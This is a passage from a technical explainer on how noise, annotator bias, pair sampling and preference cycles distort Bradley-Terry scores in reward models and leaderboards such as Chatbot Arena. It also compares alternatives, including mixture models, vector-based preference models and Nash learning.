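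Jha also examined the 2,885 comparisons in which the two experts agreed with each other and so did the two crowdworkers. In 9.2% of these, the experts chose one response and the crowdworkers chose the other, which makes the vote an even split. The crowdworkers may have missed something, or the experts may have different standards, but chance could also produce these splits. If all four people chose at random, both experts would pick one response and both crowdworkers the other one time in eight. Random choices on about a fifth of MultiPref's 10,461 comparisons would therefore produce as many of these splits as Jha found.

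Another of Jha's results counts against near-equal quality as the main cause of disagreement. Jha grouped the comparisons by how far apart the two language models were in overall strength. The expert and crowd majorities differed on 48% of pairs from closely matched models and 51% of pairs from widely separated ones. If near-equal quality caused most of the disagreement, the rate should have been lower for the widely separated models. This evidence is weak, though, because a model's overall strength is only a rough guide to the quality of any one response.

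A review would reveal more if the original annotators saw the experts' reasons and judged the pair again. Those who had overlooked an error should change their choice, while those who prefer short answers should not. Similarly, OpenAI's researchers agreed more after discussions in the 2020 summary study. Many of their initial disagreements may have come from missed details, although some researchers may have given way to their colleagues.

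## How do noisy and inconsistent judgements distort the fitted scores?

Errors in judgement can change the order of the fitted scores, the size of the gaps between them, or both. If carelessness weakens every preference equally, the gaps shrink but the order stays the same. A shared taste for long answers can give the wrong response the highest score, even when the model fits the votes perfectly. When no single scale exists, the fitted order can be wrong even if most annotators chose the better response in every pair.

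### Noise and lapses

Suppose annotators choose A over B 70% of the time and B over C 60% of the time, so the Bradley-Terry model requires them to choose A over C 77.8% of the time. If tiredness halves the log-odds for every pair, the rates become 60.4%, 55.1% and 65.2%. The odds of choosing A over C still equal the product of the other two odds, and the fitted scores keep their order but are half as far apart. Noise that shrinks the log-odds of every pair by the same factor changes only the unit of the scale.

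Lapses shrink wide fitted gaps more than narrow ones because they cap the preference rate. The table applies the earlier lapse formula to a case where 20% of votes are coin flips.

| True rate | Observed rate | True log-odds | Observed log-odds | Shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 58% | 0.41 | 0.32 | 20% |
| 80% | 74% | 1.39 | 1.05 | 25% |
| 95% | 86% | 2.94 | 1.82 | 38% |
| 99% | 89.2% | 4.60 | 2.11 | 54% |

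The observed rate still rises with the quality gap, so a single scale still fits the choices, but the rate levels off at 90%. The Bradley-Terry curve continues to 100%, so the model gets wide gaps wrong. If the true rates for A over B and B over C are both 90%, the true rate for A over C is 98.8%. With the coin flips, the first two rates fall to 82%, from which the product rule predicts 95% for A over C, but the observed rate is 89%.

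If annotators compare every pair equally often, lapses don't change the order of the fitted scores, because each item's average win rate shrinks towards 50% by the same factor. Lapses can change the order if annotators compare some pairs more often than others. Suppose they compare only A with C, B with D, and D with C. Without lapses, A would beat C 99% of the time, B would beat D 90% of the time, and D would beat C 90% of the time. A is slightly better than B and would win 55% of their comparisons. If annotators choose at random in 20% of comparisons, A's fitted lead over C falls to 2.11 log-odds units, but B's lead over C, which is the sum of two smaller gaps, falls only to 3.03. The fit therefore ranks B above A and predicts that B would win 72% of their comparisons.

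Each wrong answer shifts preference rates as much as two coin flips. If annotators press the wrong button on 10% of votes, the preference rates are the same as if they had flipped a coin on 20%.

Easy comparisons put an upper limit on the lapse rate. The wireframe annotators in the earlier study preferred low damage to high damage 98.3% of the time, so at most 3.4% of those votes were random. On the easiest summary comparisons in OpenAI's 2020 study, researchers agreed about 80% of the time, which corresponds to a preference rate of 89% and a lapse rate of at most about 23%. The true lapse rate is probably much lower, because some of those pairs must have been close.

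### Biases that the scores absorb

Many annotators favour longer or more neatly formatted responses, whatever the content. If this adds a fixed bonus $b$ to a response in every comparison, and attention $\beta$ is the same for every pair, Xing shows that the fitted score is exactly

$$r_i = \beta R_i + b_i ,$$

where $R_i$ is the quality that a careful judge would find. The product rule holds, so no test of the votes' consistency can detect the bias. The order is wrong whenever the difference in bonuses outweighs the difference in quality that annotators notice.

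Inattention that wouldn't change the ranking on its own can reverse it when judges are also biased. Suppose A is 2 points better than B, but judges give B a 1.5-point bonus for its length. Fully attentive judges put A ahead by 0.5 points, and A wins 62% of the votes. If they are half as attentive, A's quality advantage counts as only 1 point while B's bonus stays at 1.5, so A wins 38%.

Reward models can show the same pattern. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested reward models on RM-Bench, which checks whether a model picks the response with better content when style varies. One of their lab's earlier models was right on 88.9% of the easy pairs but only 42.1% of the hard ones, in which the worse response has the more elaborate style. Guessing would be right on about 50%. The result suggests that style had become part of the score, but the bias could have come from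 human annotators, labels written by language models, or the network's training.

A preference for whichever response comes first distorts the scores differently, because the bonus depends on position and not on the response itself. Suppose A is better than B by 1 log-odds unit and the first position is worth 0.5. A wins 82% of the votes when it comes first and 62% when it comes second. If the order is random, A wins 72% on average, close to the 73% it would win without the bias. The fitted scores still rank A above B, and the quality gap between them shrinks by only about 6%. An analyst who knows the order of each pair can recover the full gap by adding a position term to the model. If A always comes first, however, the position bonus becomes part of A's score.

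### What the fit recovers when no single scale exists

As explained earlier, maximum likelihood then finds the closest Bradley-Terry model. Pukdee and colleagues show that the measure of distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. For a true rate $p$ and a predicted rate $q$, it is

$$D(p \,\|\, q) = p \log\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q} ,$$

and the fit minimises the average of $D$ over all pairs, with each pair weighted by how often annotators compared it. Errors near certainty cost much more than errors in the middle. Predicting 99% when the true rate is 95% costs about 13 times as much as predicting 54% when it is 50%.

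More data brings the scores closer to this target but doesn't remove the misfit. Pukdee and colleagues tested this with 16 artificial items and two sets of preferences, one that followed the Bradley-Terry model and one altered to violate it without changing the closest scores. They trained a small neural network on samples of 128 to 131,072 comparisons.

| Preferences | Error in scores, smallest to largest sample | Average error in predicted rates |
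|---|---|---|
| Follow Bradley-Terry | 0.24 to 0.10 | 6.9 to 2.8 points |
| Violate Bradley-Terry | 0.25 to 0.07 | 10.2 to 6.6 points |

The network learned the target scores about equally well in both cases, but with the altered preferences, the predicted rates were still off by 6.6 percentage points on average at the largest sample size.

The closest scores can also be in the wrong order. Xing gives an example with three responses, A, B and C, whose true qualities are 2, 1 and 0. Annotators have no biases, but they notice some differences much more easily than others. The table uses one of the effect sizes for which Xing confirmed the result, and the fitted rates are calculated for equal numbers of judgements on each pair.

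| Comparison | True gap | Attention | Observed rate | Fitted rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | 0.4 | 59.9% | 46.9% |
| A over C | 2 | 0.2 | 59.9% | 72.8% |
| B over C | 1 | 2 | 88.1% | 75.2% |

The majority picks the better response in every pair, so the majority choices correctly rank A above B. Yet the fitted scores are 1.11 for B, 0.98 for A and 0 for C. With equal numbers of comparisons, the fit ranks responses by average win rate, and B averages 64% to A's 60% because it beats C decisively.

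This reversal requires attention to vary a great deal, with annotators ten times as sensitive to the difference between B and C as to the difference between A and C. Near-copies could produce this pattern. If B is C with one obvious mistake corrected, nearly everyone will prefer B to C, while A, which takes a different approach, might beat either one about 60% of the time. Adding a slightly worse copy of a response to the data can therefore raise the original's score. This effect seems small on Chatbot Arena, because correcting for related models moved no model by more than 8 Elo points.

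In Xing's example, comparing the fitted rates with the observed rates would reveal the problem, because each fitted rate is off by 13 points. Developers of reward models usually can't make this comparison, because they have only one judgement per pair.

### Which pairs were compared

The ranking in Xing's example depends on how often annotators judge each pair. If they compare B with C less than about half as often as the other two pairs, B's easy wins over C count for less and the fit puts A first, even though nobody's preferences have changed. If the Bradley-Terry model were exactly true, the mix of pairs would affect only the precision of the scores.

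*The Leaderboard Illusion* measured how unevenly models appeared in Chatbot Arena votes between January 2024 and April 2025. A model from Google or OpenAI took part in up to 34% of a day's votes, about ten times the highest daily share for a model from the Allen Institute for AI. The platform had also almost stopped showing 205 of its 243 public models, usually without announcing it. These included 80% of proprietary models and nearly 90% of open ones. Several of the paper's authors work for Cohere, whose own models compete on the leaderboard.

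The paper uses simulations to show how removing models could change a ranking. In one simulation, four models had different strengths on two types of task, and the tasks shifted from mostly the first type to mostly the second. Model B beat model D 90% of the time on the first type but only 20% on the second, so with an even mix B would win 55% of their comparisons. When D was removed halfway through, the data included B's early wins over D but not the losses that would have come later. B and C ranked higher than when all four models stayed to the end, and A and D ranked lower.

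Arena reweights votes to correct for pairs that appear too often, but reweighting can't replace missing votes on a new mix of prompts if one of the models has already left the platform. The simulation doesn't establish how far any real ranking moved, because it uses assumed win rates and an assumed size for the shift.

In a second simulation, seven models followed the Bradley-Terry formula exactly and played 2,000 matches. When every model could meet every other, the fitted ranking was correct. When each could meet only a few opponents, four of the seven were ranked in the wrong place. Since the formula was correct, these errors come from pairs of models that met rarely or never. If two groups of models never meet, the votes provide no information about the gap between them.

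Selective reporting can also turn random noise into a consistent advantage. *The Leaderboard Illusion* found that Meta privately tested 27 model variants on the platform before it released Llama 4, and that developers could choose which scores to publish. If 27 variants were equally good and each score had a standard error of 10 points, the highest score would be about 20 points too high on average.

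The best pairs to compare may depend on whether the analyst needs the order of the items or the gaps between them. In *Optimal Pairwise Comparison Procedures for Subjective Evaluation*, Webb and Picinali (2025) simulated listening tests with up to 32 sounds, reversed 10% to 40% of the judgements at random, and compared six ways of choosing the next pair. Their own method, which pairs sounds with similar current scores while keeping all the sounds linked by comparisons, gave the most accurate rankings. A Bayesian method, which picks the comparison expected to be most informative, generally gave the most accurate scores, but methods that paired similar sounds could outperform it when the judgements were very noisy. Repeated knockout tournaments did no better than random pairs. Before measuring the error in the scores, Webb and Picinali fitted an S-shaped curve to align them with the true scores,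 which may have removed some of the distortion caused by reversed judgements.

A reward model's training pairs also need to resemble the pairs it will later score. Pukdee and colleagues measure this with an index they call connectivity, which is low if two sets of scores could agree on nearly all the training pairs and still differ widely on the responses the model will later score. They trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public data sets and tested them all on pairs from one of them, UltraFeedback.

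| Training data | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 9.0 | 82.2% |

The two data sets with low connectivity focus on safety, while UltraFeedback covers general requests. SHP has the highest connectivity but came second in accuracy, so connectivity doesn't fully explain the results. Pukdee and colleagues attribute UltraFeedback's lead to its wider score gaps. Four data sets are too few to establish a general relationship. Another reward model supplied the test labels, so accuracy here means agreement with that model.

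### Near-certain preferences

An item that wins every comparison has no finite score, and the score of an item that wins nearly every comparison depends heavily on single votes. If A wins 99 of 100 comparisons with B, the gap between their scores is 4.60 log-odds units, and changing one win to a loss would reduce it to 3.89. If A wins 60 of 100, the same change would reduce the gap by only 0.04.

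This problem arises on almost every pair used to train a reward model. With one judgement per pair, the chosen response has an observed preference rate of 100%, so widening that pair's score gap always improves the fit to that pair. The gaps stay finite because the network uses the same features to score many pairs, the judgements on some pairs conflict with those on others, and training eventually stops.

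A small error in a near-certain preference rate can cause a large error in the predicted rate for a pair that nobody has compared. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (Xu and Kankanhalli, 2024) considers data in which A beats B 99% of the time and B beats C 2% of the time. Two models trained on these data learn rates of 99.99% and 98.01% for A over B. By the product rule, the first model predicts that A will beat C 99.5% of the time, and the second predicts 50%. (The paper gives the first prediction as 96%, but its own formula gives 99.5%.)

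In log-odds, the gap between A and B is 9.2 in the first model and 3.9 in the second, and the gap between A and C differs by the same 5.3. This difference is hard to see in rates near 100%, where the curve is almost flat. Xu and Kankanhalli prove that the same sensitivity arises for any smooth link function that rises from 0% to 100% and treats the two items symmetrically.

The paper's formula for the size of the sensitive region implies that, if the two known rates were equally likely to take any values, an error in one of them would more than double in the predicted rate about 7% of the time and grow more than tenfold about 0.3% of the time. Such amplification is therefore rare unless near-certain preferences are common, as they might be in safety data where almost everyone rejects a harmful response.

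Xu and Kankanhalli also looked for the effect in a language model. They trained Llama 3 8B on made-up preferences between dogs, cats and birds, using direct preference optimization, which applies the Bradley-Terry formula to a language model without a separate reward model. In each data set, the first animal beat the second 99% of the time. The rate for the second over the third ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of 5 points, and no training example compared the first with the third. By the product rule, the first animal should beat the third 0% of the time when the second never beats the third, and 84% of the time when the second beats the third 5% of the time. The trained models' preferences jumped from near 0% to near 100% after small changes in the data. But some jumps happened where the theory didn't predict them. The researchers think these may reflect the language model's existing biases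 or difficulties in training.

### How few votes can change the top rank?

Even a well-fitting scale can give a fragile ranking if two items are nearly tied. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports that removing 0.003% of the votes could change the top model on Chatbot Arena. That would be about two votes in a set the size of the one Xing analysed, which had 57,477.

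Trying every possible set of votes would take far too long, so Huang and colleagues estimate how much each vote contributes to the gap between two models, remove the votes that do most to keep the leader ahead, and fit the scores again. Refitting confirms every change they report, but the method may miss other small sets of votes that would also change the ranking.

Upsets have the most influence on the scores because, in a Bradley-Terry fit, a vote's pull is proportional to the difference between the result and its predicted probability. If the model gives the favourite a 98% chance, a win for the favourite has a pull of 0.02 and a loss has a pull of 0.98, or 49 times as much. A careless vote on a lopsided pair can therefore distort the scores more than one on a close pair.

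These are the votes whose removal affects the ranking most, and removing two at random would almost never change the leader. The result mostly shows that the top two models were too close to rank with confidence, and is weak evidence about whether a single scale fits. Huang and colleagues found that narrow score gaps made rankings more fragile. Rankings from MT-bench, which uses expert annotators and carefully written prompts, were more robust than Arena's. Rankings based on human votes were about as fragile as those based on language models' votes.

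### Do repairs restore the scale?

Annotators often disagree. In MultiPref, the two experts disagreed on about half of all pairs. But disagreement isn't the same as error, and a correction that removes all disagreement also removes information about how close the responses are in quality.

Keeping only unanimous judgements exaggerates the fitted quality gaps. Suppose three annotators judge each pair independently, and each prefers A 70% of the time. All three choose A with probability 0.343 and all three choose B with probability 0.027, so A wins 93% of the pairs that remain. This filtering exactly triples the log-odds, and therefore every gap, but preserves the order and the product rule. Taking the majority's choice instead raises a 70% rate to 78% and a 95% rate to 99.3%. This multiplies the first gap by 1.5 and the second by 1.7, so it changes the gaps' relative sizes as well as widening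 them.

Label smoothing is a common training method in which a developer treats each choice as, say, 90% certain instead of 100%. The score gap that best fits a single judgement is then 2.2 log-odds units instead of infinite. This prevents runaway scores and reduces the sensitivity that Xu and Kankanhalli describe. But smoothing changes the target rates in the same way as reversing 10% of the labels, so it compresses wide gaps just as lapses do. To undo the effect of lapses, a developer would have to include the lapse rate in the link function, so that the model allows for some careless votes even when the gap is very wide.

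Votes from more sensitive annotators carry more information. In the tilted-bar experiment, the steepest individual slope was six times the shallowest, so for a small gap, one vote from the most sensitive participant carried as much information as about 36 from the least sensitive. A model with a separate slope for each annotator can account for this if each person has judged enough pairs. But with text, a consistent minority taste can look like poor judgement. If most annotators prefer detailed answers, someone who always prefers short ones will disagree with them even on easy pairs, and the model may give that person's votes little weight.

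**Relabelling.** Liu and colleagues ran the most extensive test of this repair. They collected 40 million preference pairs, mostly from public sources, and corrected them in two stages. In the first, people checked a small set of labels using search engines and other tools, and language models labelled more pairs, guided by similar human-checked examples. The researchers repeated this eight times, each time adding pairs like those their reward model had got wrong. In the second stage, they mainly kept pairs whose original label agreed with a reward model trained only on human-checked labels and with either the language-model judges or their best reward model, which left about 26 million pairs.

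In an early version of the project, training on 12 million extra pairs without this selection gave no improvement over the starting model, whereas training on selected pairs steadily improved the results. A separate test shows that the quality of the checking also mattered. The scores are averages over several benchmarks.

| Human checking | Benchmark average |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 71.0 |
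| Annotators see only the conversation and responses | 71.4 |
| Annotators also see guidelines for each pair | 72.1 |
| Annotators also use search engines and other tools | 74.2 |

Selection by language models alone added 0.1 points. Human checking added 3.2 points when annotators could use search engines and other tools, but only 0.4 when they had just the conversation and responses. This suggests that many annotators miss real differences when they can see only the text.

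Liu and colleagues also took pairs from the 14 million they had discarded, swapped the chosen and rejected responses, and added them to the training data. This raised their best model's average score from 85.8 to 88.6. Swapping labels should help only if more of them were wrong than right. The extra data could also have contributed, though adding unselected pairs earlier had made no difference. The 35% of pairs discarded is not an estimate of the label-error rate, because models did most of the discarding and also produced many of the original labels.

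Selecting pairs by agreement between models could strengthen a bias that the models share, but in this case the bias towards style seems to have weakened. On the hard pairs in RM-Bench, the new 8-billion-parameter model was right 86.5% of the time, compared with 42.1% for the lab's older and larger model. The lab ran these tests itself, and most of them check only whether the better response gets the higher score. They are therefore evidence that relabelling improves the order of the scores, but they provide little evidence about the gaps between them.

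One category of another benchmark, RewardBench 2, does depend on the gaps between scores. Its questions have several equally good answers, so a model has to score the correct answers close together and well above the wrong ones. The best relabelled model scored 86.5 overall and 83.9 in this category. A competing 70-billion-parameter model scored lower overall, at 80.5, but higher in this category, at 90.6, so a model that orders responses better doesn't necessarily space them better.

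### Which uses depend on the gaps?

Picking the best of several responses requires only the right order, as noted earlier. Other uses depend on the gaps in different ways.

| Use of the scores | What has to be right |
|---|---|
| Picking the best of several responses | which response comes first |
| Ranking models on a leaderboard | the order |
| Training a language model to score highly | the relative size of the gaps |
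| Adding a helpfulness score to a safety score | the relative size of the gaps and the unit of each scale |
| Predicting how often people will prefer one response | the gaps, the unit and the link function |

Training a language model to score highly usually includes a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. The ideal result gives a response $y$ a probability proportional to

$$\pi_0(y)\, e^{\,r(y)/c} ,$$

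where $\pi_0$ is the starting model's probability, $r$ is the reward score and $c$ is the strength of the penalty. If equal noise on every pair has halved all the score gaps, halving $c$ gives the same trained model as before. This makes an error in the unit easy to repair, provided the developer tunes $c$ by looking at the results.

Lapses shrink wide gaps proportionally more than narrow ones, so no single value of $c$ can correct both. If 20% of judgements are coin flips, a gap of 2.94 shrinks to 1.82 and a gap of 0.41 shrinks to 0.32. Multiplying $c$ by 0.62 restores the wide gap but makes the narrow one about 29% too large. The trained model would then favour slightly better responses too strongly relative to much better ones.

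Skywork's relabelling process used both the order of the reward scores and the preference rates they predicted. In the first stage, Liu and colleagues used the predicted preference rate $p$ to decide how many similar pairs to collect. For each pair that the model got right, they collected $8(1-p)$ similar ones, rounded up. If lapses had reduced the predicted rate from 95% to 86%, they would have collected two pairs instead of one. In the second stage, they decided whether a pair needed another check based only on whether the model preferred the same response as the existing label, which depends on the order of the scores.

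## Do models without a single scale predict human choices better?

No published comparison shows that models without a single scale predict people's choices between responses much better than models that give each response a score. In the most closely matched test on human judgements, the gain in accuracy was about two percentage points. Most other reported gains were measured on language models' choices, on preference cycles that researchers constructed, or on benchmarks that mark one response as better without recording how many people prefer it.

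### What a fair comparison requires

A statistical test can reject the Bradley-Terry model without showing that any other model predicts new choices better. With enough votes, a test can detect an error of half a percentage point, but a more flexible model may make larger errors because it also fits chance patterns in the votes. On held-out Arena votes, models with hundreds of extra parameters predicted choices barely better than Bradley-Terry scores alone.

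*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the Bradley-Terry model as a local approximation to a complex feedback process. It recommends judging a reward model by its accuracy on held-out pairs, its calibration and its effect on the system trained with it. To test whether the single scale limits prediction, researchers also need human labels and competing models matched in size and training data, since a gain could otherwise come from a larger network or better data.

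Accuracy alone misses errors in the predicted rates. Suppose people prefer A to B 70% of the time. A model that predicts 70% and a model that predicts 95% both match 70% of the votes. Their log losses are 0.61 and 0.93, compared with 0.69 for a coin flip, so the overconfident model does worse than guessing. Accuracy can also be as high as possible when no scale fits. In the running example with rates of 70%, 60% and 65%, no scale fits, but the fitted scores pick the majority's choice in every pair. No other model could be more accurate, so only a test of the predicted probabilities could detect an improvement.

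### Mixtures of several scales

A mixture Bradley-Terry model drops the assumption that one set of scores explains every choice. It has several scales, and each choice follows one of them, selected at random. The version that Chawla and colleagues use also allows for coin flips:

$$P(i \text{ over } j) = \sum_k \pi_k \left[\frac{\alpha_k}{2} + (1-\alpha_k)\,\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_{ik}-s_{jk})}}\right],$$

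where $\pi_k$ is the share of choices that follow scale $k$, $s_{ik}$ is item $i$'s score on that scale, and $\alpha_k$ is the share of those choices that are coin flips.

Three equally common scales with wide gaps can reproduce the cycle from Ana, Ben and Chloe's rankings, with a two-thirds majority in each pair. But no mixture of this kind can reproduce a cycle with a 70% majority in each pair, however many scales it has. The choices on each scale could come from a person whose ranking varies at random, so the earlier two-thirds limit for mixtures of rankings applies.

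Chawla and colleagues fitted the mixture to human answers to the self-driving car dilemmas, which come from the Moral Machine experiment. They used dilemmas with one person on each side and 50 types of person, defined by traits such as age or profession and by whether the person was crossing legally. The fit found three scales, with weights of 59%, 26% and 15%. To summarise such weights, Chawla and colleagues calculate an effective number of components,

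$$k_{\text{eff}} = \exp\Big(-\sum_k \pi_k \log \pi_k\Big),$$

which is 1 if one scale has all the weight and 3 if three scales share it equally. For the human answers it was 2.57, with a 95% interval of 2.48 to 2.67. The largest component tended to protect children and pregnant women. The next largest protected doctors, executives and people crossing legally, at the expense of children and pregnant women.

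The weights are shares of comparisons, not of people, so they don't show that 59% of participants held the first view. They also depend on a prior that favours few components and on a limit of five components. Chawla and colleagues recovered up to four components well in simulations, but they had generated the simulated data from the mixture model itself. Raheja and Pochhi report that pairwise choices can't identify the mix of preferences without assumptions about the form of each component.

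Chawla and colleagues tested prediction on held-out pairs, but only for the choices of seven language models. They left out all the comparisons of a fifth of the pairs at a time and measured the squared error of the predicted rates. The mixture matched or beat a single scale in most of the 28 combinations of language model and task. The gains were largest for the self-driving car dilemmas and the half-lives of isotopes, and small or absent for jokes and city populations. They did not run this test on the human answers, so the 2.57 components describe only how the mixture fits existing human choices.

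A component can reflect a recurring mistake rather than a set of values. On the city task, DeepSeek-R1 14B ranked Denver third of 50 in two components and 41st in the largest one. City populations have only one correct order, so these components reflect a recurring mistake about Denver.

### A range of quality for each response

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) keeps a rating scale but gives each response a probability for every rating instead of a single score. The probability that A wins is the chance that a rating drawn for A is higher than one drawn independently for B:

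$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \sum_{s} p_A(s) \sum_{t<s} p_B(t).$$

This drops the assumption that perceived quality varies the same way for every response. The continuous version includes the Bradley-Terry model as the Gumbel case described earlier.

Suppose half the annotators rate a response 2 and the other half rate it 8. It wins half its comparisons with a response that everyone rates 3, and half with one that everyone rates 7. To fit those win rates, Bradley-Terry would have to give all three responses the same score, but the response rated 7 always beats the one rated 3. Rating distributions can even produce cycles. Three responses with ratings distributed like the payouts of the three lotteries in the earlier example would form the same cycle.

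The model draws the two ratings independently, so it doesn't account for tastes that affect both. Suppose an improved version of the divisive response gets a 3 from annotators who gave the original a 2, and a 9 from those who gave the original an 8. Every annotator prefers the new version, but the formula predicts that it wins only 75% of the time. Models of this kind therefore can't explain why votes between related language models are so lopsided.

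The paper's best distributional model averaged 74.2% accuracy over four benchmarks, compared with 68.6% for a Bradley-Terry model built by DeepSeek. But the Bradley-Terry model did better on the one benchmark that uses votes from Chatbot Arena. It was right on 68.3% of pairs, while the distributional models, which ranged from 7 to 72 billion parameters, were right on 61.1% to 65.3%. The competing models were built on different language models, so neither result shows how much using distributions affects accuracy.

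### Vectors instead of scores

A general preference model gives each response a vector, a list of several numbers, and calculates the log-odds from the two vectors. It drops the product rule but keeps the requirement that swapping the two responses reverses the sign of the log-odds. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, build the vectors from pairs of numbers. With a single pair, where A has the vector $(a_1, a_2)$ and B has $(b_1, b_2)$, the formula is

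$$\log\frac{P(A \text{ over } B)}{1-P(A \text{ over } B)} = a_1 b_2 - a_2 b_1 = L_A L_B \sin(\varphi_B - \varphi_A),$$

where $L$ is a vector's length and $\varphi$ is its angle.

Responses A, B and C form a cycle if they sit on a circle of radius 1 at 0°, 120° and 240°. The angles from A to B, B to C and C to A are all 120°, which has a sine of 0.87, so A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with log-odds of 0.87, or 70% of the time. If the second number is 1 for every response, the formula becomes $a_1 - b_1$, which is the Bradley-Terry model.

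With longer vectors, the model adds up several such terms. Zhang and colleagues prove that with $2n$ numbers per response, it can reproduce any set of log-odds among $n$ responses. A model that flexible makes no prediction about A and C from votes on the other two pairs. To predict new pairs, it must use short vectors or infer the vectors from the text, as Zhang and colleagues do with a language model.

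Two numbers per response are too few if a fourth response beats every member of a cycle. The fourth response can only beat vectors within the half-circle that follows its own angle, and a cycle always extends beyond a half-circle. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, prove this and propose a hybrid that adds an ordinary score:

$$\log\frac{P(A \text{ over } B)}{1-P(A \text{ over } B)} = (r_A - r_B) + v_A^{\top} W v_B ,$$

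where $r$ is the score, $v$ is the vector, and $W$ is a matrix that makes the last term change sign when A and B are swapped. A high enough score lets the fourth response beat all the others. Huang and colleagues also argue that vectors without a score fail for some cycle at any fixed length. Their proof fixes the vectors of the cycle in advance, though, and with four or more numbers per response, other vectors give the same preferences and leave room for a response that beats them all.

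The hybrid resembles Xing's split of the Arena votes into scores and a cyclic remainder, but the hybrid's vector term is purely cyclic only if its vectors average to zero. In one trained model they averaged about (0.13, −0.51), so the vector term also contributed to the ranking. Its size is therefore not a measure of how cyclic people's preferences are.

### How large are the gains?

Zhang and colleagues report near-perfect accuracy on cyclic preferences they constructed for the test, where a Bradley-Terry model did no better than guessing. Huang and colleagues, who follow the same approach, start from a data set that rates each response on several criteria. They choose three responses so that A beats B on one criterion, B beats C on another and C beats A on a third, then label each pair by its own criterion, so the labels don't record anyone's overall judgement. A Bradley-Terry model gives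 all three responses the same score, so it has to fail such a test. The test shows that the vectors can learn a cycle, but not that people's preferences contain any.

Zhang and colleagues also report consistent gains on RewardBench, which tests whether a model prefers the response marked as better. Huang and colleagues retrained all three kinds of model on the same 80,000 comparisons, starting from the same two language models. The next table shows their average accuracy, with the better result from two vector lengths for the vector and hybrid models.

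| Starting model | Benchmark | Bradley-Terry | Vectors only | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | RewardBench | 79.76% | 80.99% | 82.20% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | RewardBench | 90.46% | 91.14% | 91.99% |
| Gemma 2B | RewardBench 2 | 55.93% | 56.40% | 57.63% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | RewardBench 2 | 70.10% | 70.08% | 70.95% |

The hybrid leads in every row, which is some evidence of a real advantage, but the gains are small. Picking the better of two versions on the test itself also slightly favours the vector and hybrid models. RewardBench 2 has between 102 and 495 questions in each of its six categories, so each model's average across them has a standard error of about 1.2 or 1.3 points. The error in the difference between two models depends on how often they miss the same questions, and Huang and colleagues give no intervals. They emphasise the hybrid's lead in the category with several equally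 good answers. For the Llama models, that lead is one question out of 102 (74.51% to 73.53%).

Small design changes moved the results by similar amounts. When Huang and colleagues removed individual features from the hybrid, its average on RewardBench 2 changed by between −1.14 and +0.58 points. One reduced version built on Llama scored 71.25%, higher than either full version.

Neither benchmark records what share of people would choose each response. For RewardBench 2, the developers established most of the correct answers with programs, language-model judges and manual checks. The results are accuracies, so they don't show whether the predicted preference rates are any closer to people's actual rates.

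Huang and colleagues then used the preference models to train a language model and had GPT-4o-mini judge its responses. With preference models built on Gemma, the win rate after three rounds of training was 43.0% for the hybrid and 40.1% for Bradley-Terry. With those built on Llama, the two win rates were almost equal, at 40.6%. GPT-4o-mini agreed with a human annotator on 88% of 500 pairs, so it is a reasonable judge, but the win rates are only indirect evidence of how well the preference models predict human choices.

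### Nash learning from human feedback

If preferences are cyclic, a developer also has to decide what a language model should learn, because no response beats all the others. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, train a network that reads both responses together and predicts the preference rate, without giving either one a score. They then look for the language model $\pi$ that does best against its strongest possible opponent $\pi'$:

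$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\, \min_{\pi'}\, P(\pi \text{ over } \pi').$$

The solution is a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing only its own behaviour. The language model at this equilibrium wins at least half its comparisons against any other model.

Suppose 35% of annotators share Ana's ranking (A, B, C), 35% share Ben's (B, C, A) and 30% share Chloe's (C, A, B). B has the highest average win rate, so a language model trained only to maximise a Bradley-Terry score would always give B, even though 65% of annotators prefer A to B. The Nash solution gives A 40% of the time and B and C 30% each, and annotators prefer it half the time against any of the three responses. If Ben's and Chloe's shares were swapped, the score-maximising model would switch from always giving B to always giving A, while the Nash solution would move only ten percentage points of probability from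 A to C. Munos and colleagues use a similar example to argue that the Nash solution reflects diverse preferences better and is less sensitive to small changes in the mix of annotators.

However, varying responses at random doesn't match them to readers. Someone who wants a short explanation would still get one of the other two 70% of the time. Koriyama and Liang (2026), in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, also object that preparing for the strongest opponent is pessimistic and may not be the right goal for training a language model.

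Munos and colleagues' comparison of a pairwise network with a reward model comes closest to a fair test on human labels. The pairwise network correctly predicted about 78% of held-out judgements of summaries, and a reward model of the same size about 76%. The gain may not come from cycles in people's preferences, because a network that takes both summaries as input can detect that one includes a fact the other omits, which would help even if preferences were transitive. Accuracy also doesn't show which model predicts preference rates better.

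### When are scores good enough?

Scoring many responses takes much less computation than predicting preferences between pairs. To compare 16 responses, a reward model processes each one once, whereas a pairwise network must process 120 pairs. The pairwise network's prediction can also depend on which response comes first, and checking both orders doubles the computation. The general preference model avoids processing every pair because it computes one vector per response.

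A scale also needs less data to fit, because it has far fewer parameters than there are pairs. If the scale is roughly right, each vote helps predict preferences for many other pairs. A model that allows any pattern of preferences has to estimate more from the same votes, unless it can infer likely patterns from features of the text.

Scores may predict choices only slightly worse than a perfect model, even when a test rejects them. If people prefer A to B 70% of the time, B to C 60% and A to C 65%, a perfect model would have an average log loss 0.049 below that of a coin flip. The best Bradley-Terry scores achieve about 90% of that improvement. Scores do worse on strong cycles. If each item in a cycle beats the next 70% of the time, the best scores are equal and predict no better than a coin flip. But if only one pair in 20 belonged to such a cycle, a perfect model of the cycles would raise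 overall accuracy by one percentage point. The gains in the benchmark results are about that size, so small gains are compatible with either rare cycles or none.

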